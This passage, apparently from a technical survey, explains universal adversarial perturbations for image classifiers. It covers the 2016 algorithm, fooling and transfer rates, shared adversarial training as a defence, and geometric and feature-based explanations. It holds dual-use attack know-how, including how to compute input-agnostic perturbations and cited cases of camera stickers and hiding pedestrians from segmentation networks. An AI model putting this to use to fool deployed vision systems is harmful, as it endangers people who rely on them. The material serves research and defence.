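| Per-image | For most images x, there is an r(x) within the budget such that k(x + r(x)) ≠ k(x). |
| Universal | There is one v within the budget such that, for most images x, k(x + v) ≠ k(x). |

The universal condition is stricter because v has to be chosen before the image is known. Any v that meets it also meets the per-image condition, with r(x) = v for every image. So if a network resists every per-image perturbation within a budget, it also resists every universal perturbation within that budget.

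Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2019), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, stated this in terms of the average loss L:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(x,y)\big] \;\le\; \max_{\|v\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}\big[L(x+v,\,y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+r,\,y)\Big] .$$

The first inequality holds because an attacker may choose v = 0. The second holds because an attacker who can choose a different perturbation for each image can also use the same one for all of them. If a network still classifies 45% of images correctly under every per-image perturbation within the budget, it classifies at least 45% correctly under any universal perturbation within the same budget.

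But small perturbations for individual images don't guarantee a small universal one. If 100 images each lie at distance 1 from a flat boundary, and the directions to the boundaries are all perpendicular to one another, then every image has an r(x) of norm 1. A shared v crosses an image's boundary only if its component in that image's direction is at least 1, so v needs a norm of at least √n to cross n boundaries. If the norm is limited to 1.2, per-image attacks fool the network on all 100 images, but a universal attack can fool it on only one.

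### Building the perturbation image by image

The 2016 algorithm takes a set X of m images, a budget and a target fooling rate. It starts with v = 0 and goes through the images in turn:

1. If k(x_i + v) already differs from k(x_i), it moves on to the next image.
2. Otherwise, it runs DeepFool from the point x_i + v to find a small additional step that changes the label:

$$\Delta v_i \approx \arg\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad k(x_i+v+r) \ne k(x_i) .$$

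3. It adds this step to v and projects the sum back to the budget, v ← P(v + Δv_i).

After each pass through X, the algorithm computes the fooling rate of v on the whole set and stops once the rate reaches the target. As in PGD, the projection P clips v for an ℓ∞ budget, and for an ℓ2 budget it shortens v without changing its direction.

The projection can undo the effect of the additions. Suppose image A's label changes when v's first coordinate reaches 1, and image B's label changes when v's second coordinate reaches 1. Ignoring DeepFool's slight overshoot, the algorithm adds (1, 0) for image A and (0, 1) for image B, so v = (1, 1), with an ℓ2 norm of 1.41. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, the projection leaves v unchanged, and v fools the network on both images after one pass.

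With a budget of 1.2, the projection shortens v to (0.85, 0.85), which doesn't fool the network on either image. Further passes don't help, because v ends up alternating between about (0.89, 0.80) and (0.80, 0.89). Yet (1, 0) is within the budget and works for image A. v had this value after the first step, but the published algorithm doesn't keep the best v found so far. The norm also matters, because an ℓ∞ budget of 1.2 would allow (1, 1), whose largest coordinate is 1.

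The algorithm is not guaranteed to reach its target, even if it runs forever. It looks for a universal perturbation within the size limit, not the smallest one. It succeeds only if the steps it takes for some images also help with many others.

The result also depends on the order of the images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled X five times for GoogLeNet and got five different perturbations. Their patterns looked similar, but the normalised inner product of any two was at most 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A network therefore has many universal perturbations, which later made it hard to train networks to resist them.

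### Fooling rates on ImageNet

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class on average, and tested it on the 50,000 validation images. With pixel values from 0 to 255, they limited each perturbation to an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 or an ℓ∞ norm of 10. Either limit is about 4% of the corresponding norm of an average image.

"Universal adversarial perturbations" reports attacks on six networks. CaffeNet is a close relative of AlexNet, the VGG networks are a family from Oxford, and ResNet-152 is by far the deepest, with 152 layers. The table gives the fooling rates on the images used to compute the perturbation v and on the validation images.

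| Network | ℓ2, images used | ℓ2, validation | ℓ∞, images used | ℓ∞, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.4% | 85.6% | 93.1% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 85.9% | 87.0% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.7% | 90.3% | 78.5% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 86.9% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.9% | 82.0% | 80.8% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 89.7% | 88.5% | 85.4% | 84.0% |

The fooling rates on new images are at most 2.4 percentage points below those on the 10,000 photographs used to compute the perturbation. The perturbation therefore exploits a general property of ImageNet photographs. Deeper networks were not clearly more resistant, since ResNet-152 was fooled more often than the two deeper VGG networks under the ℓ∞ budget.

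With the ℓ∞ budget, the perturbations for CaffeNet and VGG-F changed the label of more than 90% of validation images, as did the ℓ2 perturbation for VGG-16. The validation images come from the same collection as those used to compute v. As evidence beyond ImageNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show a video demonstration and four photographs taken with a phone.

*Universal adversarial perturbations* describes the perturbations as quasi-imperceptible and supports this with example images, not with a test on viewers. A blogger who reviewed the paper in a post with the same title noticed little at first glance, but on zooming in could see a swirling pattern, most clearly in plain areas such as sky.

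With 500 images instead of 10,000, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a less effective perturbation that still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation images. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so at least half of them had no image in the set of 500, and the perturbation must have carried over to kinds of objects absent from the set.

The wrong labels followed a pattern. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet with an arrow from class i to class j if v gave most images of class i the label j. The graph had separate clusters, and in each of them most arrows led to a single label, such as "great grey owl". The algorithm wasn't designed to favor these labels. In a linear classifier, a long enough v would similarly move every image into the class whose score it raised most, but GoogLeNet had several dominant labels.

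### Other networks

The universal perturbations also transferred across models. In the next table, each row is the network Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the perturbation for, and each column is the network they tested it on. The ℓ∞ budget is again 10.

| Computed for | CaffeNet | VGG-F | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 74.0% | 39.9% | 39.9% | 47.7% | 48.0% |
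| VGG-F | 71.8% | 93.7% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 48.4% | 47.4% |
| VGG-16 | 55.8% | 63.4% | 78.3% | 73.1% | 56.5% | 63.4% |
| VGG-19 | 57.2% | 64.0% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 43.8% | 46.2% | 39.2% | 39.8% | 78.9% | 45.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 46.3% | 46.3% | 47.0% | 45.5% | 50.5% | 84.0% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the perturbations "doubly universal" because they generalize across both images and networks. The term is generous for transfer across networks, where the fooling rate averages 52% over the 30 pairs of different networks. It exceeds 70% only between networks of similar design, namely VGG-16 and VGG-19, and VGG-F and CaffeNet. The rate also depends on the source network. Perturbations made for VGG-16 averaged 62% on the other five networks, and those made for GoogLeNet averaged 43%.

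Per-image perturbations do not transfer much better. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, FGSM examples made for one Inception network caused error rates of 45% to 55% in the others. The comparison is rough because the networks, perturbation size limits and measures differ. Still, an attacker who can't inspect the target network may lose little by using the same perturbation for every image.

In *Combining Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Kühne and Tödtli (2020) tried to reproduce the 2016 paper's results and studied two ways of making one perturbation for several networks. They judged their own results too weak to support general conclusions.

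### Training against universal perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to make VGG-F resistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further. They first computed ten universal perturbations. During five more passes through the training data, they left each image unchanged with probability 0.5 and otherwise added one of the ten, scaled to the smallest size that fooled the network on that image. They had found that this scaling led to less overfitting than adding perturbations at full size.

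They then computed a new universal perturbation for the fine-tuned network. This is the right test because an attacker would also adapt to the new weights. The fooling rate on validation images fell from 93.7% to 76.2%. When they repeated the whole procedure with ten new perturbations, the rate rose to 80.0%, and more rounds did not bring it below 76.2%.

Mummadi and colleagues suspect that such networks overfit to a fixed collection of perturbations. This would fit the finding that a single network has many nearly perpendicular universal perturbations, since many would remain after it learned to ignore ten of them. Computing a new universal perturbation for every weight update, as adversarial training does with per-image perturbations, could prevent this, but it is far too slow because finding a perturbation that works on unseen images requires a large set of images.

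Their solution, shared adversarial training, computes perturbations that each have to work for only a few images. They divide each training batch of d images into groups of s and run PGD once for each group. In each step, PGD averages the loss over the group, follows the sign of its gradient, and clips the result to the budget. They then add the finished perturbation to all s images in the group and update the weights as usual. With s = 1 this is ordinary adversarial training, and for larger s it takes about the same amount of computation.

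The justification extends the inequality between the two kinds of loss. Let ρ⁽ˢ⁾ be the average worst-case loss when groups of s images share a perturbation. For group sizes that double each time,

$$\rho_{\text{per-image}} = \rho^{(1)} \ge \rho^{(2)} \ge \rho^{(4)} \ge \dots \ge \rho^{(d)} \ge \rho_{\text{universal}} .$$

Merging two groups of images never helps the attacker, who must then use one perturbation for both groups instead of one for each. Ordinary adversarial training therefore minimises a loose upper bound on the universal loss, and increasing the group size s tightens that bound. A perturbation that works on a group of 64 images may still fail on other images, so the attack used in training is not itself universal.

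When images share one perturbation, the cross-entropy loss causes a problem because it has no upper limit. Suppose PGD, which tries to maximize the average loss, can either reduce the correct label's probability to one in a million for one image and leave it at 0.9 for another, or reduce it to 0.1 for both. The average loss is about 7.0 in the first case and 2.3 in the second, so fooling the network on only one image gives the higher loss. Mummadi and colleagues therefore cap the loss of each image at −log 0.2, or about 1.6. The averages become 0.86 and 1.6, so fooling the network on both images now gives the higher loss.

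They measured robustness by the smallest ℓ∞ norm, in grey levels, at which they could find a universal perturbation that made a network misclassify 75% of images. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet with 93.25% accuracy on clean images had a robustness of 14.9. Shared adversarial training with s = 64 raised this to 22.7 without reducing accuracy, and to 44.1 for a network with 90% accuracy. At the same accuracy, ordinary adversarial training came within about 5 grey levels of these results, which surprised the researchers.

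Both kinds of adversarial training protected models better than the 2016 fine-tuning method, including against universal perturbations made by the 2016 algorithm. They were also faster. One pass through the training data took 189 seconds, compared with 3,118 seconds for the 2016 method.

On photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, the robustness of an ordinary network was 8.4. Shared adversarial training with s = 32 increased it to 15.0 without reducing accuracy, and to 25.6 when accuracy fell from 77.6% to 72.7%. A universal perturbation of 25 grey levels is plainly visible, so an attacker can still fool the network, but only with a change that people can notice.

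The results for ordinary adversarial training were different on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The task was segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel, for example as "road" or "pedestrian". In the targeted attacks, the perturbation had to make the network output the labels of one particular scene regardless of the input image, with 95% of the pixels matching. The table gives the ℓ∞ norms, in grey levels, at which the attacks succeeded. Both defended networks performed about equally well on unaltered images.

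| Attack | Undefended | Adversarial training | Shared, s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, targeted | 19.9 | 62.5 | 111.7 |
| Universal, untargeted | 8.5 | 25 | 47.8 |
| Per-image | about 3 | 11 | 5.9 |

Compared with ordinary adversarial training, shared training nearly doubled the size a universal perturbation must be to fool the network, but roughly halved the size required of a per-image one. So a network can withstand universal perturbations many times larger than the per-image perturbations that fool it, as the definitions allow.

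Mummadi and colleagues explain the trade-off by what each kind of perturbation can do to an image. An attacker who knows the image can add features of the target scene and also weaken features already there, such as the edge of a windowsill. A universal perturbation has to work on images with edges in different places, so it can't remove them and has to add stronger features of its own. Training on shared perturbations therefore teaches the network mainly to ignore added features. The explanation is plausible and fits the perturbations they show, but the evidence comes from one pair of networks on one task, and the norms in the table are only upper limits on robustness.

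### What each attack requires

An attacker using per-image perturbations needs to get the exact image before the classifier does, compute at least one gradient, and deliver the altered image in time. This is easy for someone uploading a picture to a website, but difficult for someone attacking a live camera, who would have to intercept every frame between the sensor and the network. With a universal perturbation, the attacker computes the perturbation in advance and can add it to images they haven't seen.

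Mummadi and colleagues therefore consider universal perturbations the more realistic threat to some physical systems. They cite Juncheng Li, Frank Schmidt and Zico Kolter, who showed that a semi-transparent sticker on a camera can act as a universal perturbation of everything the camera records. They also cite an earlier attack on segmentation by Metzen and colleagues, in which a universal perturbation hid nearby pedestrians from the network. An emergency braking system that relied on such a network might fail to react. Both attacks were on undefended networks.

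Being able to compute v in advance is usually a greater benefit than the saving in computation. A single pass of the universal algorithm over 10,000 images can call DeepFool 10,000 times, which would take more than two hours for GoogLeNet by the timings in the DeepFool paper. In that time, an attacker could perturb 10,000 images one by one with DeepFool, or 100,000 with FGSM. Once v exists, attacking another image takes only an addition, but the attacker needs a very large number of images before v saves time overall.

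Both kinds of attack need a network's weights to compute gradients. The universal attacker needs them only while computing v, whereas the per-image attacker needs them again for every new image. An attacker without access to the target's weights can use a substitute network for either attack. *Fast Feature Fool* (Mopuri, Garg and Babu, 2017) gives this use of transfer as the reason adversarial attacks are dangerous in practice. Universal perturbations computed on a substitute have an average fooling rate of 52%, compared with 78% to 94% when computed on the target itself.

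Unlike per-image attacks, the 2016 algorithm needs a sample of images similar to those the attacker expects. Fast Feature Fool computes a universal perturbation without any data. According to Mummadi and colleagues, a later data-free method by Mopuri's group had fooling rates similar to the 2016 algorithm's.

A universal perturbation is also less dependable than one computed for a single image. It leaves the label unchanged on 6% to 22% of images, and someone who adds v to images they never see can't tell which ones. An attacker who has the network's weights and perturbs each image separately can check the result and continue until the label changes.

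Reusing v also gives a defender a fixed pattern to look for. Some researchers have added classifiers to a network to recognise and reject images carrying a universal perturbation. Naveed Akhtar and colleagues put a small network in front of the classifier to detect the perturbation and compensate for it. Mummadi and colleagues object that such additions make the model slower, and that the tests assumed an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. An attacker who did know could include the extra components when computing v, and it is unclear whether the defences would still work.

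## After 2016: why a shared perturbation exists, and why it must be larger

Universal perturbations work on images that the algorithm never used, so the decision boundaries near different images must have something in common. To find out how much, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues scaled several vectors to the same ℓ2 norm in their 2016 paper and added each one to the ImageNet validation images. At a norm of 2,000, the universal perturbation changed 85% of CaffeNet's labels, while a random vector changed only 10%.

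The mean of the ImageNet images had a fooling rate far below 85%, as did the single-photograph perturbations mentioned earlier and the sum of the per-image perturbations over all the images used to compute v. The failure of the sum is the most puzzling, because it includes a step towards the decision boundary for every one of those images.

### How much longer v is than r(x)

The smallest perturbation that changes the label of x is r(x), so a universal perturbation must be at least as long as r(x) for every image x it fools. The 2016 paper and the DeepFool paper lead to different estimates of how much longer it is.

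Random noise gives the first estimate. In a space of d dimensions, a random vector of length L has a component of only about L/√d along any fixed direction, so it needs a length of about √d·‖r‖ to cross a boundary at distance ‖r‖. The 2016 paper puts this length at about 20,000 for most ImageNet images. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is 388, so ‖r‖ is about 50.

The second estimate uses the average ratio ‖r‖/‖x‖ of 0.0027 that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured for CaffeNet with DeepFool. An average ImageNet image has a norm of about 50,000, so ‖r‖ is about 135.

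| Starting figure | Norm of r(x) | 2,000 divided by that norm |
|---|---|---|
| √d·‖r‖ ≈ 20,000 | about 50 | about 40 |
| ‖r‖/‖x‖ = 0.0027 | about 135 | about 15 |

Both ratios are calculated from published figures, and neither paper states one. The disagreement may come partly from averaging, since a few images far from any boundary raise a mean but don't affect what holds for "most" images. The image norm may also contribute. Networks of the time usually subtracted the average image from their input, which roughly halves the norm of a photograph. If the DeepFool ratio refers to such images, the second estimate of ‖r‖ falls to about 60. Carlini and Wagner reported an ℓ2 norm of 0.32 for Inception v3 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 82 on a scale of 0 to 255. This lies between the two estimates, although their images were larger and their attack was stronger.

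A universal perturbation with a norm of 2,000, spread evenly over a photograph, changes each value by about 5 grey levels. A per-image perturbation with a norm of 50 to 135, spread the same way, changes each value by only 0.13 to 0.35 grey levels, so rounding to whole grey levels would erase it but not the universal one.

A factor of 15 to 40 probably overstates how much larger a shared perturbation must be, because the 2016 algorithm doesn't look for the shortest v. Later algorithms fool more images within the same ℓ∞ limit. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) lists one that fools VGG-16 on 97.4% of images, compared with 78.3% for the 2016 algorithm. The factor also depends on the norm and the task. In the street-scene experiments of Mummadi and colleagues, universal perturbations of an undefended network had to have about three times the ℓ∞ norm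 of per-image ones.

### One step across many boundaries

Suppose k images each lie at distance 1 from a flat boundary, and let nᵢ be the unit vector from image i straight towards its boundary. A shared perturbation v changes the label of image i if v·nᵢ is at least 1. If all the nᵢ are the same vector n, v = n works for every image and has a norm of 1, the same as a per-image perturbation. If the nᵢ are all perpendicular to each other, the shortest v is their sum, which has a norm of √k, as in the earlier example. If two of the nᵢ point in exactly opposite directions, no v works for both images, since moving towards one boundary means moving away from the other.

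The cases between "identical" and "perpendicular" matter most for real networks. If every pair of normals has the same cosine c, the shortest shared perturbation is again a multiple of their sum, and its norm is

$$\|v\|_2 = \sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,c}} .$$

For 10,000 images with perpendicular normals, this is 100. With c = 0.01 it is just under 10, and adding more images never raises it above 1/√c = 10. So even a very weak tendency for the normals to point the same way limits the length of v, however many images it must fool. In this idealised model, a cosine of 0.0006 would account for a universal perturbation 40 times as long as the per-image ones, and a cosine of 0.004 for one 15 times as long.

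Opposite normals are the reason why a single perturbation could change only about half of the labels in the logistic regression for 3s and 7s. A third class can remove this obstacle. Take images with two coordinates and the class scores

$$z_1 = x_1, \qquad z_2 = -x_1, \qquad z_3 = x_2 - 2 .$$

An image at (1, 0) gets label 1, and an image at (−1, 0) gets label 2. The nearest boundary for both is the line between classes 1 and 2, at distance 1, so their per-image perturbations are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which sum to zero. But a perturbation just longer than (0, 3) gives both images label 3. It is just over three times as long as either per-image perturbation because it moves both images across a more distant boundary, to a label they can reach by the same step.

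This would explain both the failure of summed perturbations on CaffeNet and the dominant labels on GoogLeNet, such as "great grey owl". Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that dominant labels occupy large regions of the image space, but did not test this. In the example above, label 3 dominates because its region lies in the same direction from both images, not because the region is large.

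### Directions that many boundaries share

To test whether the boundaries of a deep network are related in this way, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed r(x) for many validation images on CaffeNet. Because r(x) is the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary, it always meets the boundary at a right angle, and dividing it by its length gives the unit normal there. They made these unit vectors the columns of a matrix N and computed its singular values, which measure how strongly the columns concentrate along each of a series of perpendicular directions.

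N has only one nonzero singular value for a linear classifier with two classes, whereas its singular values decline slowly if its columns are drawn at random. CaffeNet's singular values declined much faster than in the random case, so a few directions captured much of the variation among the normals.

The researchers then kept the 100 strongest directions, picked a random vector of norm 2,000 in the subspace they span, and added it to images not used to compute the directions. This vector fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of those images, compared with 10% for a random vector in the full space.

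A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Within 100 dimensions, a random vector of norm 2,000 has a typical component of 2,000/√100 = 200 along any given direction, compared with about 5 in the full space. If every normal lay entirely within the subspace and every boundary were flat and at distance 50, the component would be large enough to cross the boundary for about 40% of the images. At distance 135, the figure would be 25%. The normals of a real network lie only partly in the subspace, and each image has boundaries with many classes, so the agreement with 38% could be partly luck. If the boundaries are flat, lengthening a random vector can't carry more than half of the images across their nearest boundary, because the vector points away from that boundary for the other half.

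The 2016 algorithm finds a direction within the subspace that works on as many images as possible, and the researchers gave this as the reason for the gap between 38% and 85%. A shared subspace also explains why a few hundred images are enough to compute a v that works on new ones, since those few hundred only have to reveal the common directions. According to the 2021 survey, Khrulkov and Oseledets later reached a fooling rate of about 60% on ImageNet with just 64 images, using the directions that a network's inner layers amplify most. The survey also reports that Dai and Shu raised the fooling rate by 9% by changing how the 2016 algorithm updates v. For each image, their version adds a step that points in a similar direction to the previous one, rather than the smallest step.

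The subspace also makes it less surprising that five universal perturbations for the same network were nearly perpendicular. Two random vectors in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.1, which was the largest value between any two of the five. Many nearly perpendicular vectors can therefore lie in the same subspace.

### Curved boundaries

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, turned the shared-normals idea into a theorem and then argued that it was not enough. Suppose every image is at distance 1 from a locally flat boundary, and all the normals lie in a subspace of m dimensions. Then there is a vector v with

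$$\|v\|_2 \le \frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\delta}$$

such that either v or −v changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ of the images. With m = 100 and δ = 0.2, the bound is 82. For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, the normals are differences between class weights, which span at most 999 dimensions, and the bound is about 260. Without any shared subspace, m would be 150,528 and the bound about 3,200.

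In deep networks, the normals usually spread over more dimensions than there are classes, so the theorem guarantees only that a fairly long v exists. The shortest v could be much shorter than this bound, so the theorem does not rule out the flat model, and the case for curvature depends on the experiments.

A boundary is positively curved, in their sense, if it bends around the image so that the region with the image's label is like the inside of a disc. If an image is 1 unit inside the edge of a disc of radius 50, the shortest way out is 1 unit long. A path at a right angle to that one leaves the disc after √(2 × 50 − 1) ≈ 9.95 units in either direction. If the boundary were flat, this path would run parallel to it and never cross it.

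So if the boundaries near most images curve in the same direction, a vector along that direction fools the network on all of them, even if their normals are opposite or have nothing in common. Both v and −v should work. In the curved model, v changes the label whenever

$$\kappa\,\|v-r\|_2^2 + r\cdot(v-r) \ge 0 ,$$

where ‖r‖₂ = 1 and κ measures the curvature. This describes everything outside a disc of radius 1/(2κ), so the disc of radius 50 has κ = 0.01. (The paper's definition has the inequality the wrong way round, which would make the unaltered image count as fooled, but the proof has it right.)

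For a subspace of m dimensions in which the boundaries curve this much in most directions, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved that some v fools the classifier on a share of at least 1 − δ of the images, apart from those for which the curvature assumption fails, with

$$\|v\|_2 \le \frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}} .$$

The first term allows for vectors that lean slightly away from an image's boundary, and the second is the length of the sideways path. With κ = 0.01, m = 100 and δ = 0.2, the bound is about 31, and stronger curvature lowers it.

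The proof also gives a way to construct a shared perturbation by finding the shared curved directions and picking a random vector among them. The researchers tried this with a LeNet network on CIFAR-10. For 100 images, they computed the second derivatives that describe the boundary's curvature near each image, averaged them, and kept the directions with the largest average curvature. Across 1,000 validation images, the boundaries curved positively in these directions on average.

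Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then picked random vectors from this subspace, with a fifth of the norm that random noise needs to fool the network on most images. These vectors fooled it on nearly 85% of validation images. The 2016 algorithm needed at least 2,000 images, rather than 100, to reach about the same rate. Random vectors from the subspace of normals fooled the network on far fewer images. This is the best evidence that curvature contributes something that shared normals do not, but it comes from one small network and a dataset of ten classes.

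For ImageNet, they plotted cross-sections of CaffeNet's boundary. It was almost flat along random directions but curved sharply along the universal perturbation from the 2016 algorithm, although that algorithm does not search for curvature. LeNet and a Network in Network model also shared some curved directions, which would explain why universal perturbations transfer across models. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018), by Saumya Jetley, Nicholas Lord and Philip Torr, also found that images largely share the curved directions. Positive curvature limits how far an image can move in a direction before its label changes. If many images share such a direction, a universal perturbation must therefore exist, and higher curvature makes it smaller.

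Curvature does not explain why per-image perturbations are small. In the disc example, the shortest way out is 1 unit whatever the radius. The 2020 review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* likewise says that how easy it is to fool a classifier on one image depends on the distance to the boundary, not on the boundary's shape. It adds that the directions in which a network's loss is curved tend to be ones in which an attacker can fool it, and that universal perturbations lie mostly in the highly curved directions that images share.

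Adversarial training against per-image attacks makes the loss surface less curved, and Mummadi and colleagues found that it also protects against universal perturbations. The curvature explanation predicts this, but the same training also moves the boundaries further from the images, which would help against both kinds of attack even if the boundaries kept the same shape.

### Patterns that predict the label

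The geometric accounts do not explain why training produces boundaries with these shared directions. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed an answer for per-image perturbations in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They called a property of an image a useful feature if it correlates with the correct label, and called that feature non-robust if a small perturbation can reverse the correlation. A network trained only for accuracy uses both robust and non-robust features, including faint patterns that people don't notice. On this view, an attacker succeeds by altering patterns that do predict the label.

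In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) repeated the main experiment behind this claim and extended it to universal perturbations. For each training image, they chose a new label at random, computed a small perturbation that made a network output that label, and stored the perturbed image with the new label. Nearly all the labels in the resulting dataset look wrong to a person, and only the perturbation connects each image with its label. They then trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

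Park and colleagues used ten broad classes built from ImageNet, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. With per-image perturbations, the new ResNet-18 classified 74.5% of the ordinary test images correctly, so these perturbations contain patterns that help to recognise real objects. When they used universal perturbations instead, the new network reached only 23.2%.

They also tried perturbations that had to work for K images at once:

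| Images sharing a perturbation (K) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

The decline is uneven, but most of the useful information is gone once 32 images share a perturbation. Using only similar images hardly helped. Universal perturbations computed from images of a single class gave 23.9%, and those from a single subclass gave 27.1%.

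Part of the drop could have another cause. When many images share a perturbation, the dataset contains fewer distinct patterns, and a network may learn to recognise those exact patterns without learning anything general. Park and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test. They added perturbations made for one ResNet-18 to images, then gave the images to another ResNet-18 and to a VGG16, counting only those on which the attack had worked on the first network. For every target class, the per-image perturbations produced the target label on the other networks more often than the universal ones did. If perturbations transfer because different networks learn the same patterns, universal perturbations use fewer of those patterns.

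This contrasts with the "doubly universal" perturbations of 2016. The two results are compatible because any change of label counted as a success in 2016, whereas Park and colleagues required a particular label.

When magnified, universal perturbations aimed at "bird" or "feline" showed recognisable parts of birds and cats' heads, while per-image perturbations looked like noise. Park and colleagues cut 64 random patches from a universal perturbation, tested each separately, and found that the most effective patches were the most recognisable. When they shifted perturbations across the image by more than eight pixels, per-image perturbations did no better than chance, but universal ones still worked on some images. A universal perturbation has to work on images with objects in different places, so it can't depend on exact alignment with any of them.

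The explanation of Ilyas and colleagues therefore applies to both kinds of perturbation, but accounts for much more of the per-image kind. It also does not predict how large a shared perturbation has to be.

### Images as noise

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020), Zhang, Benz and colleagues measured how much the image and the perturbation each contribute to a network's output. They fed an image a, a perturbation b and the sum a + b into VGG19 separately, and recorded all 1,000 class scores each time. They computed the correlation between the scores for the sum and the scores for each part. A part dominates the output if its correlation is near 1 and has little effect if it is near 0.

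To check the measure, they added the two images in each of 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the label of one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those pairs, that photograph had the higher correlation with the sum. When they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale of 0 to 1, to an image, the correlation between the image and the sum was 0.91.

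When a universal perturbation aimed at the label "sea lion" was added to a photograph, the sum still looked like the photograph, but its class scores correlated strongly with those of the perturbation and hardly at all with those of the photograph. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the universal perturbation contains features of its own and that the images act like noise to it. Untargeted universal perturbations showed the same pattern less strongly. With a per-image perturbation for "sea lion", the scores of the sum correlated only weakly with those of the perturbation, and the photograph still dominated, yet the network gave the wrong label. Such a perturbation produces the features of the target class only in combination with its image.

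The correlation for targeted perturbations is not very surprising by itself, because the attacker optimised them to raise the score of one class whatever the image. The measurements in the main text also use only one photograph and one target class. But the claim that images are only noise can be tested, because it implies that an attacker could compute v on photographs unrelated to the network's training data.

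The same group did this in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations are Not Bugs, They are Features* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). They computed targeted perturbations with an ℓ∞ norm of at most 10 on four sets of photographs, including COCO and VOC, which contain everyday objects, and Places365, which contains scenes. The table gives the share of images that received the target label, averaged over eight targets.

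| Images used to compute v | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 48.6% | 59.9% | 75.0% | 71.6% | 66.3% |
| COCO | 47.2% | 59.8% | 75.1% | 68.8% | 65.7% |
| VOC | 46.9% | 58.9% | 74.7% | 68.8% | 65.2% |
| Places365 | 42.6% | 60.0% | 73.4% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

Replacing ImageNet lowered the success rate by at most 7 percentage points, and usually by far less. Counting any change of label as a success, the perturbations computed on COCO fooled VGG16 on 92.2% of images, compared with 78.3% for the 2016 algorithm using ImageNet photographs. The particular objects in the images therefore matter little. However, all four sets consist of natural photographs, so the experiment does not show that any kind of background would work.

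This explanation covers only universal perturbations, and it describes their effect on a network more than why a small v can have that effect. Zhang and colleagues present it as independent of boundary curvature, but it is compatible with an explanation based on curvature. Jetley, Lord and Torr had argued that universal perturbations behave like class features because they follow highly curved directions.

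The group's 2021 survey says that explanations based on linearity, high dimension or overfitting account for per-image perturbations but do not easily extend to universal ones. That is too strong for linearity, because a linear classifier with many classes does have universal perturbations. But in a deep network the gradient differs between images, and the linear explanation does not predict how much of the gradient the images share.

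### Interference inside the network

More recent work looks for the cause in the way networks store information. Here a "feature" means a direction in the network's internal activations that stands for some concept, such as "has fur". A layer with 500 units has room for only 500 perpendicular directions. If a network represents more concepts than that, some directions must overlap, an arrangement called superposition. If the layer's activations are the sum of unit feature vectors fᵢ with strengths aᵢ, the network reads feature j as

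$$f_j\cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(f_i\cdot f_j) .$$

The second term is interference, which usually stays small because few features are active at once. An attacker can make it large by activating many features slightly. If 100 features each have an overlap of 0.05 with the target and the attacker raises each by 0.1, the target rises by 0.5 without the attacker changing it directly. This is similar to the 2014 linear explanation, in which many small changes to pixels add up, but here the changes are to features.

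Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small models that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition and mostly made the models easier to attack, except for one dip in vulnerability where features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. For ResNet18 on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly. They found that a sparse autoencoder, a tool for separating overlapping features, reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, and they took this as a sign of less superposition. The ResNet18 evidence is therefore indirect, and it covers only the effect of adversarial training on superposition, not the effect of superposition on robustness.

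Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a task in which they could recompute the correct label after every attack. Each input consists of groups of numbers, one group per class, and the correct label is the group with the largest sum. Their model is linear. It multiplies the input by a matrix W to get a small number of hidden values, and computes a score for each class from these using a weight vector w. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best perturbation for turning class j into class k is

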